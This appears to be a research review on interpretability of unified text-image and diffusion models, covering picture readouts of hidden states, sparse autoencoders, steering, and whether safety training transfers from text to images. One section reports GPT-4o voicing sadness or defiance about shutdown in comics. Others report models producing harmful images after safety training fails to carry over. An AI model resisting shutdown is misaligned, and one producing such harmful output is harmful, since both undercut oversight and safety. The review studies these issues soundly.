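Two stricter tests kept a word the same and changed its context. In one, two descriptions ended in the same word, such as "trunk" for both an elephant and a tree, and the V-Lens had to show the right object for both. In the other, a word appeared twice in one sentence with different meanings, such as a whiskered seal and a wax seal, and the V-Lens had to get both right. The scores for ambiguous words are averages over two versions of each sentence, with the meanings in opposite orders.

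| Model | Descriptions, of 30 pairs | Ambiguous words, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 2 | 12.5 |
| Show-o2 | 8 | 15 |
| SenseNova-U1 | 4 | 15 |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 | 6 | 15 |

The results for ambiguous words are clearly better than chance in every model. Liquid and Janus-Pro, which generate images token by token, did nearly as well, with 12 and 11.5. The results for descriptions are poor, and those for BAGEL and SenseNova-U1 could be luck. The difference makes sense because "seal" names both candidates, so the model only has to choose between them. With a description, it has to infer the object, such as an elephant from its trunk.

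The V-Lens also fails to show concepts that the models evidently have, so a missing picture is no evidence that a concept is absent. In "A candle and a sandwich were on the table. He ate it", the word "it" refers to the sandwich. If the second sentence is "He lit it", the word refers to the candle. BAGEL named the right object in 78% of texts like these. But in a set of 20 such pairs, the V-Lens never showed both objects correctly for BAGEL or HunyuanImage 3.0. It did so for four pairs with SenseNova-U1 and 16 with Show-o2.

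Braun and colleagues studied only objects, colours and visible states. They haven't established that the V-Lens can reliably show numbers, relations or abstract ideas, and it's hard to see what picture would reveal an intention to deceive. Each picture also takes 9 to 110 seconds to produce, so checking every token of a long answer would be slow.

### Pictures compared with readouts in words

Existing methods can already turn hidden states into words. The logit lens applies the model's final word-prediction step to an earlier hidden state and lists the most likely words. The J-lens does the same after estimating how the remaining layers would transform the state. Braun and colleagues compared both with the V-Lens on a separate set of 16 questions, leaving out any that a model got wrong. They counted a text readout as successful if the start of the object's name was among the ten most likely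 tokens. The table shows how many objects each method found at layer R on the last word of the description ("animal" in the elephant question), and how many it found at the best later position and layer.

| Model | V-Lens, description | Logit lens, description | J-lens, description | V-Lens, later | Logit lens, later | J-lens, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL, of 15 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
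| Show-o2, of 15 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 7 | 8 |
| SenseNova-U1, of 14 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 13 | 13 | 14 |
| HunyuanImage 3.0, of 12 | 8 | 1 | – | 1 | 8 | – |

Pictures did much better than text readouts at the description itself, partly because the logit lens is designed to show what the model might write next, and the next word after "animal" is "live", not "elephant". The V-Lens puts the state where a noun would go and prompts the model for a picture of it. The comparison also favours pictures because the judges chose from a handful of options, while the text readouts had to pick out the name from the whole vocabulary.

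The V-Lens's advantage mostly disappears later in the sequence, and in HunyuanImage 3.0 the logit lens found eight objects there while the V-Lens found one. The two readouts seem to complement each other. When the V-Lens did succeed at later positions, it was often at tokens with little meaning of their own, such as the markers that open the model's turn in a chat.

In Show-o2, just before the model answered, the V-Lens showed the described object for 11 of 15 questions at layer 24 and for none at layer 27. The lens still worked at layer 27, since it showed an object named in a plain sentence at both layers in all 15 cases. Presumably the hidden state had changed from representing the described object, such as an elephant, to representing the answer, such as Africa.

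In another test, the researchers asked Show-o2 to copy an unrelated sentence while thinking about a bicycle. The hidden state of the word "the" in the copy produced a picture of a bicycle, but it didn't when the instruction to think about one was removed. Across many such trials, 97 of the 105 successful readings came from "the". HunyuanImage 3.0 copied the sentence closely enough in only 46 of 112 attempts, which gave 13 successful readings, 12 of them at the final full stop. A model can evidently represent a concept that doesn't appear in its text, and its image generator can sometimes reveal that concept. But the researchers knew which object to look for, and the test gave the model no incentive to hide it.

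### Training text with pictures

Because the image generator turns a hidden state into a picture through ordinary calculations, an error in the picture can also serve to correct the hidden state. Braun and colleagues call this lens tuning. For the sandwich sentence, the target is a picture z of a sandwich that the model itself drew earlier. The program mixes it with noise e, as in normal diffusion training, and inserts the hidden state h of "it" into the drawing request c. The loss is:

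L = ‖f(zₜ, t, c(h)) − (e − z)‖²

Here f is the image generator's estimate of the direction from the image to the noise. Training keeps the generator's weights frozen and changes only adapters, which are small sets of weights added to the layers that process the text before R. The loss falls if those layers make the hidden state of "it" more useful for drawing a sandwich.

On new texts, training with pictures raised the share of pairs in which the V-Lens showed both objects correctly from 2% to 86% in BAGEL, from 11% to 94% in SenseNova-U1 and from 6% to 86% in HunyuanImage 3.0. The improvement generalised best to new nouns and sentence forms, and less well to new verbs. Training the models to name the object in text barely improved the V-Lens pictures. But training the hidden state of "it" to resemble that of "sandwich", without any pictures, worked nearly as well as training with pictures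 in SenseNova-U1 and about equally well in HunyuanImage 3.0.

Making the object visible also did little to improve the models' answers about it. On types of questions not used in training, BAGEL's accuracy stayed at 76%, SenseNova-U1's fell from 82% to 78%, and HunyuanImage 3.0's rose from 71% to 75%. One would expect a larger improvement if the pictures had exposed exactly the information the models use to answer.

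A different task gave better results. Braun and colleagues wrote 80 short stories about objects that might change, such as a slice of white bread that someone either toasts or leaves in its bag. They asked the model whether the bread was now white or brown. Lens tuning used pictures of the bread in the right state, or in the wrong state as a control, but never the answers. A story counted as correct only if the model chose the right answer with the two options in both orders.

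| Model | Before training | After training on wrong pictures | After training on right pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show-o2 | 36.3% | 34.6% | 49.6% |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 | 40.0% | 47.5% | 50.8% |

In Show-o2, only the right pictures helped, so their content seems to have affected what the model wrote. The gain was about ten stories, varied a lot between three training runs, and was measured on the same stories used in training. In HunyuanImage 3.0, wrong pictures helped almost as much as right ones, so most of that gain must have another cause. Perhaps the training just made the model focus more on the object in the question.

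The researchers tested whether the trained hidden states themselves accounted for the improvement. They ran the original Show-o2 on a second set of 56 stories, but replaced the hidden states of the object's word at every layer with those from a trained copy. Correct answers rose from 41 to between 47 and 49. The replacement reproduced between 21% and 39% of the trained model's gain in confidence in the right answer.

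This is the most direct evidence that the hidden states behind the pictures also influence the text. However, the transplant moved whole hidden states, including anything else training had changed in them. The researchers didn't try a transplant from a model trained on wrong pictures, which would have shown how much of the improvement depended on the pictures' content.

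## Interpretability tools for models that generate by denoising

Sparse autoencoders and causal tracing became standard tools on language models that write one token at a time. Researchers then applied them to image diffusion models and, in 2026, to diffusion language models. Both kinds of diffusion model pass each position through the network many times, which complicates analysis. Diffusion language models are therefore the natural first place to test whether research on image generators can help people who study language models.

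### One position, many hidden states

To generate 30 tokens, an autoregressive model computes 30 hidden states at each layer. A masked diffusion model that takes 30 passes computes 900, so the analyst has to choose which ones to examine.

A model's internal states at neighbouring denoising steps tend to overlap heavily. In *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026) recorded the activations of one layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5 at six points during a 50-step generation. A linear prediction from each point to the next explained about two thirds of the variance, so much of what an analyst finds at a given step is carried over from earlier steps.

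Attention in both directions adds a second complication. In a masked diffusion model, the hidden state of "bank" may change when the model fills in "river" later in the sentence, even if the program fixed "bank" ten passes earlier.

A feature can also matter at one step and hardly at all at another. *Steering Without Breaking* (Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah, 2026) studied MDLM, a small diffusion language model that takes 1,024 passes to write a text. Features for the text's topic had completed half their growth by pass 22, but features for its sentiment took until pass 232. A researcher who looked only at pass 100 could easily conclude that the model represents topic well and sentiment poorly.

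Some studies avoid the problem by running the model once. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses causal tracing to find where a model recalls a fact, with a single pass over the blanked answer instead of the usual several. This can identify the layers and tokens that supply the fact, but not the pass in which the fact enters the text.

### Training a sparse autoencoder on a denoising model

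The autoencoder itself needs few changes. It turns a hidden state h into a list of feature strengths u, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild h:

u = TopK(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂u + b₂

L = ‖h − ĥ‖²

TopK keeps the k largest strengths and sets the others to zero. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature. If TopK keeps only features 12 and 705, with strengths 3 and 0.5, then ĥ is b₂ plus three times feature 12's direction plus half of feature 705's direction.

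Most of the new decisions concern which hidden states to train on. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made these decisions for text in *DLM-Scope*. They blanked a random share of the tokens in each passage, ran the model once and collected hidden states from two layers near the bottom of the stack, two in the middle and two near the top. Because the share of blanks varied, the training data covered every stage of denoising. For each layer, they trained one kind of autoencoder on blank positions, where the model predicts the missing token, and another on visible positions.

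That distinction wouldn't work for DiffusionGemma, which uses random tokens instead of blanks. None of these studies trains a sparse autoencoder on such a model.

Image researchers had made similar choices earlier. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) used SDXL Turbo, a distilled image generator that can make a picture in one step, so they didn't have to choose which denoising steps to train on. They picked the 4 of its 11 transformer blocks that affected the picture most, and trained on what each block added to the hidden states. With 1.5 million prompts and a 16 by 16 grid of positions, that gave 384 million vectors per block.

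Larger image models caused a different problem. In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder on the hidden states of FLUX.1, a diffusion transformer with 12 billion parameters. At first, more than 99% of the features were dead (they almost never activated). A few dozen directions held most of the variance in the hidden states, so the autoencoder mainly learned to reconstruct those. Rescaling all directions to equal variance cut the dead features to under 30%. Shabalin and colleagues regard this imbalance as unusual for a text model, so a training method that works on text may fail on images for reasons unrelated to denoising.

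### What DLM-Scope found

Wang and colleagues trained autoencoders on two diffusion language models, LLaDA and Dream-7B. Dream-7B's developers had started from an autoregressive model. For comparison, Wang and colleagues trained matching autoencoders on two autoregressive models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Each autoencoder had about 16,000 features.

To test the autoencoder's reconstructions, Wang and colleagues substituted them for a layer's hidden states and measured the change in the model's loss. The loss normally rises because the reconstruction is imperfect, but in the early layers of both diffusion models it sometimes fell. They count this in the method's favour, but a perfect reconstruction would leave the loss unchanged, so a lower loss isn't evidence of accuracy. In LLaDA, the effect generally shrank as the autoencoder used more features, which suggests that very sparse reconstructions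 remove something unhelpful from the early layers.

To name each feature, a language model read passages that activated the feature and described the pattern. It then predicted, from the description alone, which new passages would activate the feature. A feature that detected the letters "ht" scored 1.00, one for the Internet of Things 0.93, one for single-letter variables in formulas 0.71, and one for the letter "e" 0.29.

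These scores should be compared with a baseline. The feature for variables was active in 4 of 14 passages, so a judge that always answered "none" would also have scored 10/14, or 0.71. The examples show that some features are easy to name, but they are poor evidence of how many are. Most of the examples also concern spelling and vocabulary rather than the plans or intentions that alignment researchers would like to find.

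### Steering at every pass

Wang and colleagues added a feature's direction at every position in each of Dream's 30 passes, and in LLaDA only at positions that were still blank. They scored the results as:

S = C + 0.3P

C is the increase in how strongly the text expresses the concept. P is the relative fall in perplexity, so −0.39 means that perplexity rose by 39% and the text became less predictable. The table compares Qwen with the better of Dream's two autoencoders at each layer.

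| Layer | Concept, Qwen | Concept, Dream | Perplexity, Qwen | Perplexity, Dream | Overall, Qwen | Overall, Dream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.14 | −0.39 | −0.11 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.17 | −0.35 | −0.12 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 14 | 0.22 | 0.22 | −0.26 | −0.37 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 23 | 0.28 | 0.35 | −0.43 | −0.35 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 27 | 0.03 | 0.33 | −0.19 | 0.18 | −0.02 | 0.38 |

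Up to the middle layers, steering raised concept scores about equally in Dream and Qwen, and Dream's advantage at layers 1 and 10 came from a smaller loss of fluency. Dream's large lead was at layer 27, where steering had little effect on Qwen. LLaDA also beat LLaMA at the second-deepest layer, scoring 0.20 to LLaMA's 0.04.

The comparison is partly between two ways of steering, so it is too early to conclude that diffusion models have better features. Dream receives the same steering in every pass and can rewrite the rest of the sentence to fit it, whereas Qwen has to continue from what it has already written.

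The number of passes also affects the result. In one example, Wang and colleagues steered Dream with a feature for upper and lower limits. With 10 passes, the text kept repeating the same limits. With 30 it mentioned each once, and with 50 it barely mentioned them. More passes seem to give the model more chances to reduce the effect of the steering.

Perplexity is also a poor measure of fluency for repetitive text, which has low perplexity because it is easy to predict. Zhou and colleagues found that strong steering made LLaDA repeat itself, so they used a language model's fluency ratings for LLaDA instead. For Dream, perplexity and the ratings agreed well, so this problem mainly affects the LLaDA results.

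Sparse autoencoders may not be necessary for steering. On Dream, Zhou and colleagues found that their best feature method expressed the target slightly more strongly than ordinary steering vectors (98.8% against 95.5%, measured by a classifier's confidence) but produced less fluent text (2.21 against 2.96 out of 5). On LLaDA, however, ordinary vectors often failed. For images, Surkov and colleagues found that adding whole activations was highly effective, although features usually allowed finer control.

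### What the features reveal about filling order

The order in which a masked diffusion model fills its blanks strongly affects its accuracy. Wang and colleagues gave Dream 800 school maths problems and had it fill one token per pass. It answered 8% correctly when it filled positions at random, 56% when it started where the most probable token had the largest lead over the second most probable, and 59% when it started where the entropy was lowest.

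They then tracked the strongest features at each position from one pass to the next, measuring the overlap between two sets A and B as:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two sets of 10 features have 8 in common, J is 8/12, or 0.67. With random filling, the sets changed little throughout. With the two better orders, features at blank positions changed a lot early and then settled, while features in the deep layers kept changing after the program had fixed the token. The strongest feature mostly stayed the same in every order, so the changes were largely among the weaker ones.

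Wang and colleagues suggest that such signals could help design better orders. That is possible, but the evidence is a correlation across three orders in one model. Good orders fill in informative words early, and these would change the hidden states around them anyway. The feature changes might therefore result from a good order rather than be part of the reason it works. Still, an autoregressive model can't have these late changes, since its earlier hidden states never change.

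### Following a feature through time

Image researchers have tried several ways of handling the denoising steps. Surkov and colleagues reused their one-step autoencoders without further training, and these reconstructed hidden states well in both SDXL Turbo's four-step mode and the original SDXL model's 20-step process. The active features also overlapped heavily from one step to the next. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) trained separate dictionaries for different steps, while *TIDE* (2025) gave a single dictionary the step as an extra input.

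Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2024) also trained separate autoencoders in *Revelio*, and found that the best step depends on which categories are being distinguished. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose noise levels run from 0 (clean) to 1,000, features distinguished pet breeds best at level 25 and broader categories, such as ships and elephants, at level 200. Their measure of how well a feature matched a category used the spread of numeric class labels, which is partly arbitrary, and the differences for pets were small. But simple classifiers trained on the same hidden states showed the same pattern, which suggests that distinguishing fine detail requires a nearly clean picture.

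Yeung and colleagues wanted features that last through the whole process but reveal when something changes. They subtracted the part of each hidden state that the previous one predicts:

rᵢ = hᵢ − (Whᵢ₋₁ + b)

Yeung and colleagues then trained one autoencoder on the first hidden state and all these remainders. To test it, they changed the prompt partway through a generation, for instance from a cat to a tiger, at one of four known steps. The five features that changed most identified the right step in 60% of cases. For an autoencoder trained on the unsubtracted states, the figure was 25%, which is chance. However, the autoencoder trained on the remainders reconstructed the hidden states less accurately, explaining 47% of their variance instead of 58%. Yeung and colleagues caution that the timing of a feature doesn't establish what it means or what it causes.

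In *SharedSAE*, Lei and Yao (2026) used one dictionary for four blocks of SDXL and all 50 denoising steps. This let them follow a concept across the network, and they found that activity moved from the earliest of these blocks to later ones as the picture formed. Suppressing features for nudity reduced the number of pictures that a detector flagged in one set from 139 to 1. The features clearly have a strong effect on the output, though the detector's count doesn't measure how much else changed in those pictures.

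Knowing the denoising step also matters for circuit tracing, which follows how features in one layer produce features in the next. *DifFRACT* (2026) traced circuits in an image diffusion model using transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but predict a component's output from its input. Transcoders for the text side of the network that did not receive the step as an input made twice the error or needed several times as many active features.

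### When to intervene

Steering a model that generates by denoising requires choosing which steps to steer. Shabalin and colleagues steered only the first 5 of 7 steps because steering all of them left visible flaws. Even then, a feature for anime style worked on the prompt "A cartoon" but not on "A person".

Zhou and colleagues took a related idea from image diffusion to text. Tuomas Kynkäänniemi and colleagues had shown in 2024 that strengthening the influence of a prompt works better in a limited range of noise levels than throughout. Zhou and colleagues tried steering text only in a limited interval, then developed a finer version. They divided the passes into blocks and set the steering strength in block b by how much the relevant features normally grow there:

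w_b = f_b / max(f)

Here f_b is the block's share of the total growth. On MDLM, 71% of the growth in topic features occurred in the first block, so that block got full strength. A block with 7.1% would get a tenth of that strength.

The table gives MDLM's averages for topic, sentiment and style. Confidence is a classifier's confidence that the text has the desired property.

| Steering on MDLM | Confidence | Perplexity |
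|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2% | 46.0 |
| Equal strength at every pass | 89.5% | 86.3 |
| Limited interval | 89.6% | 88.5 |
| Strength follows feature growth | 89.1% | 59.7 |

Limiting steering to an interval didn't help here, though across the four models it gave better text than constant steering in about two thirds of comparisons at equal confidence. The finer schedule did even better. This is the clearest case of a technique from image diffusion helping with text, though it didn't help much until it was adapted to each text model.

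*ILRR* (2026) steers a text towards the style or content of a reference text. At every pass, it corrupts the reference to the same degree as the unfinished text. Otherwise, the difference between their hidden states would partly reflect how many blanks each contains.

### What carries over

The table sets out the evidence by tool. The last column refers only to the studies above.

| Tool | Where it works | What researchers had to change | Not tested |
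|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Image and text diffusion | Choice of steps; blank or visible positions in text; rescaling in FLUX.1 | One dictionary for a model that denoises both text and images |
| Steering with features | Image and text diffusion | Repeated pushes, sometimes at selected steps only | The same schedule for text and images in one model |
| Automatic naming of features | Image and text diffusion | Highlighted image areas instead of marked words | Whether a name stays correct at every step |
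| Causal tracing | Text diffusion | A single pass over a blanked answer | Tracing a fact from pass to pass |
| Transcoders | Image diffusion | The step as an extra input | Text diffusion |
| Features for changes over time | Image diffusion | Subtracting what the previous state predicts | Text diffusion |

Most of these methods started in language models and reached image and text diffusion models separately. Image researchers can add experience in studying how generation unfolds over the denoising steps. The methods of Yeung and colleagues look particularly easy to apply to text, since they need only a sequence of hidden states. Masked tokens may make this harder, because a token's hidden state probably jumps when the token appears, whereas a picture changes gradually.

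Findings transfer between models much less well than methods do. Image diffusion tends to fix layout before texture, and MDLM similarly settles broad matters before details, with topic emerging before sentiment. In LLaDA, however, about 72% of the growth in sentiment features came in the first eighth of the process, compared with roughly a third for topic. In Dream, all three properties emerged in the last quarter, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to its autoregressive origins. Steering times chosen by measuring one of these models would therefore be wrong for the others.

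Findings about one image model don't always hold for another, either. Kim and colleagues found that the U-Net of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older convolutional design, has features for the pose and placement of objects. They found no similar features in a diffusion transformer.

Even findings as detailed as trained dictionaries transfer between closely related models. The features that Surkov and colleagues found in SDXL Turbo also worked in SDXL, the model from which Turbo was distilled. Wang and colleagues' autoencoders for the base version of Dream also worked on its instruction-tuned version, except at the deepest layer. By contrast, Zhou and colleagues found almost no similarity (0.08) between the features of MDLM and SEDD, two text models with the same architecture and training data but different losses. Models with related losses had more similar features, but even MDLM and Dream averaged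 only 0.23.

Denoising alone is therefore little reason to expect a map of an image generator's features to apply to a language model. Shared weights would be a better reason. In MMaDA and Lumina-DiMOO, the same transformer fills in blank text and image tokens, so a researcher could train one sparse autoencoder on both and see which features respond to a concept whether it appears in text or in an image. Shabalin and colleagues suspected that FLUX.1 has features common to its text and image positions, but they trained only on the image positions.

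## Whether trained behaviour carries over from text to images

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, avoid stereotypes and talk about themselves in a measured way. If a unified model learned this behaviour mostly from text, it may behave differently when it generates images, even though the same weights produce both text and images.

Safety training seems to focus more on text than on images or video. According to *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026), training on unsafe requests is standard practice for language, but unsafe examples that include images or video are much harder to collect. The paper also reports that a direction representing refusal in text works when the unsafe request includes an image or a video. This is encouraging, but the result covers only a model's inputs and leaves open what happens when the model answers with an image.

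Pictures also have their own conventions. A comic needs a plot, for example, while a chatbot's reply is usually calm. A model could therefore answer the same question differently in the two forms, as a human writer would.

### GPT-4o on being shut down

For *Show, not tell*, an April 2025 LessWrong post, Daniel Tan and the pseudonymous eggsyntax asked GPT-4o questions about itself and had it answer in text, as a picture of a typed note or as a comic. On the question of being shut down, 2 of 12 text answers expressed sadness, as did 9 of 12 notes and 11 of 12 comics. If the form of the answer made no difference, a gap as large as the one between text and notes would arise only about 1% of the time. Still, this was a small study of one product, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many weights GPT-4o uses for both writing and drawing.

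One explanation is that OpenAI trained the model's text output more than its images. Chatbots usually go through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people rate highly. eggsyntax passed on a report that an OpenAI employee had said image generation received little or no RLHF, but conceded that this "really is pretty far from direct evidence". RLHF on text alone might still change the images indirectly, because it alters weights that image generation may also use.

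The authors also suggested that GPT-4o might have a somewhat different persona for images, or might have learned from different data. A commenter, CBiddulph, suggested that comics in the training data tend to have more drama and surprise, and the authors added this explanation to the post. eggsyntax warned that it would be premature to read the pictures as the model's "real" beliefs.

The drama of comics can't fully explain why the typed notes were sad, because a picture of a few typed lines has no characters or plot. But a short note has its own conventions, so CBiddulph tested the form separately from the medium. When GPT-4o wrote its text answers as short notes, they became defiant too. When it drew a long page of writing as an image, the writing sounded like the usual assistant.

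GPT-4o could be defiant in text, and its images weren't always defiant, so format probably accounts for much of the original difference. Safety training could still be weaker for pictures, though the sad comics are no longer good evidence for that. A long page resembles the answers GPT-4o learned to give in chat, and the training may have less influence on forms that look less like those answers.

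eggsyntax proposed checking whether comics are more dramatic on neutral subjects as well, such as what would happen if someone picked up a toad. A quick trial gave mixed results, and after CBiddulph's follow-ups eggsyntax was less certain how to explain the differences.

### The same prompt as a photo and as a comic

A larger, later study, *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (Park, Min and colleagues, 2026), varied the format of the generated images. It used 140 prompts in English and Korean that describe two people without specifying which of them plays a certain role. For example, one prompt involves a truck driver and an optometrist but doesn't say which of them fails to help. The researchers requested each scene as a photo, a storyboard and a four-panel comic, and judged whether the result followed the stereotype, reversed it or stayed neutral.

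The commercial models followed the stereotype in 25.9% of photos. The rate was 9.6 percentage points higher for storyboards and 18.2 points higher for comics. Format alone can evidently change a model's apparent behaviour substantially, which supports CBiddulph's explanation.

Park and colleagues conclude that comics amplify stereotypes, but their figures also fit a simpler explanation, that comics are less often neutral. Of the 69 English photos by Google's Nano Banana 2, 12 followed the stereotype, 7 reversed it and 50 were neutral. Of its comics, 31 followed it, 25 reversed it and 13 were neutral. Among the pictures that weren't neutral, the stereotyped share fell from 63% in photos to 55% in comics. For OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, it fell from 55% to 48% in English. A comic has to show who did what, so it has fewer ways to stay neutral. Something similar may have happened with GPT-4o, since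 a comic about being shut down has to show some reaction.

Stories written by GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash followed the stereotype about as often as the photos did. But the photos came from different models in the GPT and Gemini families, so this comparison is weak evidence about whether behaviour carries over within one network.

### Refusing to write and refusing to draw

*UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on a total of 6,802 scenarios designed to lead to harmful output, with three vision-language models judging the results. GPT-5 produced harmful output in 5.5% to 12.7% of cases on the three kinds of task with text output, and in 26.4% to 34.8% on the four with image output. For Gemini 2.5, the ranges were 26.5% to 36.4% for text and 43.5% to 53.9% for images, but Google's text and images came from two separate models.

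In text, the model itself wrote most of GPT-5's refusals. When either of the two products refused to make a picture, the refusal always came from the surrounding system, which blocked the request or returned an error. Such a filter can protect users, but its success is not evidence that the model learned to behave safely when generating images.

The text and image scenarios were not matched, which weakens the comparison. Each set started from its own list of harmful outcomes, and some categories, such as cybersecurity, appeared only in text. Part of GPT-5's gap between text and images could come from the image requests being harder or less obvious.

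Most of the open models had smaller gaps, largely because they were also unsafe in text. BAGEL's output was harmful for 54.5% of plain text tasks and 66.8% of text-to-image tasks. A low rate of harmful output doesn't always indicate good behaviour. Show-o produced nothing harmful when its instructions appeared inside an image, probably because it couldn't read them. Its average risk rating on those tasks was 1.00, on a scale where a refusal scores 0 and a harmless answer scores 1, so it hadn't refused any of them.

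*Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) counts refusals separately from harmful output. The table gives its results for four open models that use language models to generate both text and images. An output counts as harmful if it is harmful given the request.

| Model | Refused to write | Wrote something harmful | Refused to draw | Drew something harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
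| Janus-Pro | 39.8% | 34.0% | 0% | 19.7% |
| Show-o2 | 51.9% | 9.7% | 0% | 20.8% |
| Harmon | 42.7% | 18.9% | 0% | 15.6% |
| Emu3 | 2.1% | 80.8% | 0% | 15.4% |

The zeros partly reflect how the programs work, so they may not mean that the trained behaviour completely failed to carry over. A refusal is text, and open unified models usually have a separate procedure for images that makes it difficult for them to decline, as Peng and colleagues point out. A model might represent a request as dangerous and still have no opportunity to decline it.

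Harmful pictures were less common than harmful text in three of the four models. This doesn't necessarily mean the models were safer with images, because the requests differed between the two tasks and a weak image generator may fail to draw what the user asked for. BAGEL did well on requests that threatened people's privacy, but Peng and colleagues suspect it may be unable to draw recognisable individuals. The rates also depend heavily on the test. Lee and colleagues judged 64.1% of Janus-Pro's pictures harmful, more than three times the figure in the table.

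Unified models can lose some of their original safety training even on text requests. Qwen2.5-7B, the language model behind BAGEL, gave safe responses to 98.1% of malicious text requests, while BAGEL did so for 51.4%. Peng and colleagues also measured the probabilities each model assigned to the first token of its reply to 630 such requests. Qwen2.5-7B assigned about 94% of the probability to tokens that typically begin a refusal. For Tar-7B, another unified model built on it, the figure was 17%, and for BAGEL about 0.002%. If a developer turns a language model into a unified one without repeating the safety training, there may be little safe behaviour left to carry over to images.

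### Training one kind of output and testing the other

Comparing finished models can't separate the effects of training from the other differences between text and images. A better test is to train a model on one kind of output and measure the change in the other.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Fairness of Unified Multimodal Large Language Model for Image Generation*, came fairly close to this with VILA-U, a model that predicts text and image tokens with one transformer. They asked it for pictures of people in 50 occupations, 160 for each, and used a classifier to label the apparent gender. For each occupation, the bias is:

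bias = |share of men − share of women|

A value of 0 means an even split, and 1 means everyone appears to have the same gender. VILA-U averaged 0.89, or a split of about 94 to 6. The researchers then made a balanced set of synthetic portraits and trained copies of the model on it in different ways.

| Change to VILA-U | Gender bias in its pictures |
|---|---|
| None | 0.89 |
| Prompt asks for diversity | 0.56 |
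| Trained to produce text from the portraits | 0.83 |
| Trained to produce the portraits from text | 0.27 |
| Trained to draw, with an added penalty for imbalance | 0.25 |

Training on text output barely affected the images, and had less effect than changing the prompt. The gender bias was in the language model, which also writes the text, and not in a separate image component. When the prompt mentioned no gender, the language model's image tokens already resembled those it produced when the prompt named the dominant gender.

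This is the most direct evidence that a change in one output can fail to reach the other, but it is flawed because the text training taught VILA-U to identify people's gender and race in pictures. That is a different skill from treating groups evenly, so there was no fair behaviour in text to carry over. Some of the failure to generalise is also unrelated to the divide between text and images, since training the model to draw men and women equally did not reduce the racial bias of its pictures, which rose slightly from 0.48 to 0.51.

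Liu and colleagues also found that Janus often declined to assign a gender to an occupation in text, yet its pictures had a gender bias of 0.87. They call this "partial alignment". However, the text question offered "unknown" as an answer, while a portrait can rarely leave the person's gender open. A fairer comparison would count the gendered pronouns in short stories that Janus writes about a nurse or an engineer.

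In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) trained Janus-Pro on text to refuse requests for one kind of picture, using a harmless subject as a stand-in for a dangerous one, and to keep accepting others. The model then refused 89% of plainly worded requests for that subject and none of the requests for other things. So text training can control whether a unified model agrees to draw, if it answers in words first. But the refusals depended on how the request was worded, and the model could still draw the subject as well as before. Refusal training in ordinary language models doesn't necessarily remove knowledge either, so keeping the underlying ability may not be a problem specific to images.

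The same researchers also trained in the other direction, teaching Janus-Pro and Harmon to draw 600 fictional people from their names. They changed only the weights of the language model inside each system, which also produce text. Both systems learned to draw the faces accurately, but they did little better than guessing on multiple-choice questions about a person's eye colour, hair colour, hairstyle or accessories. This was a test of knowledge, though, and a general trait such as politeness might transfer more easily than 600 separate faces.

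None of these studies trains a trait such as calmness or caution in text alone and then measures it on matched requests for text and images from the same model. Such a test would also have to keep the format constant, for instance by requesting the same short note as text and as an image, and let the model decline before it draws. UniAR would be a reasonable candidate because a steering vector for happiness or sadness already works on both its text and its images. Researchers could then look for the layer where its internal states for the two outputs diverge, which eggsyntax hoped an open model would make possible.

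## The case for and against giving image interpretability more priority

Image interpretability, meaning research into the internal workings of models that generate images, takes time that researchers could spend on other work. For example, researchers comparing what happens inside a model when it writes and when it draws could instead study language models that already work as agents.

### Why image generators could wait

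The argument for leaving image generators until later is that few people can do interpretability research, so they should study agents first. The alignment failures that worry researchers most come from agents that might deceive people, and an image generator isn't an agent.

Much of the case for interpretability rests on the risks posed by agents. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, names deception and power-seeking as a major concern. He explains that behaviour is a poor guide to either, since a deceptive model may also lie when questioned.

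Amodei also describes how the field moved from images to language. From 2014 to 2020, mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the computations inside a network, mostly dealt with vision models. Researchers found neurons that detect wheels and cars, and worked out that the car detector responds to wheels underneath. Amodei and Chris Olah, who started much of this work, turned to language when they left OpenAI to found Anthropic. The change evidently wasn't because images were too hard to study, although the early vision models only recognised pictures and couldn't make them.

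The argument has always left out misuse. Amodei hopes that looking inside models will show what dangerous knowledge they have and help developers block the tricks that extract it. That would be useful for any model that can reveal such knowledge, whether or not it has goals. OpenAI addressed the same worry when it tested whether its image model could write out answers about biology in a picture.

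Unified models weaken the claim that image generators aren't agents. If one transformer plans, calls tools and generates images, the image generator is part of the agent. That alone doesn't make image generation a good place to start studying the agent. The same transformer may also translate Finnish, but that isn't a reason to study its Finnish to find out whether it deceives people. Shared weights make image interpretability a priority only if studying how the model generates images would reveal something about the agent that studying its text wouldn't, or would reveal the same thing with less effort.

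### A debate from 2024

In early 2024 Sonia Joseph, a researcher at the Canadian AI institute Mila, released Prisma, a software library for applying interpretability tools from language models to vision models. Joseph and Nanda's announcement, *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*, called it "crucial" to build up interpretability outside language. Joseph reasoned that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the mental work people can, would include multimodal abilities.

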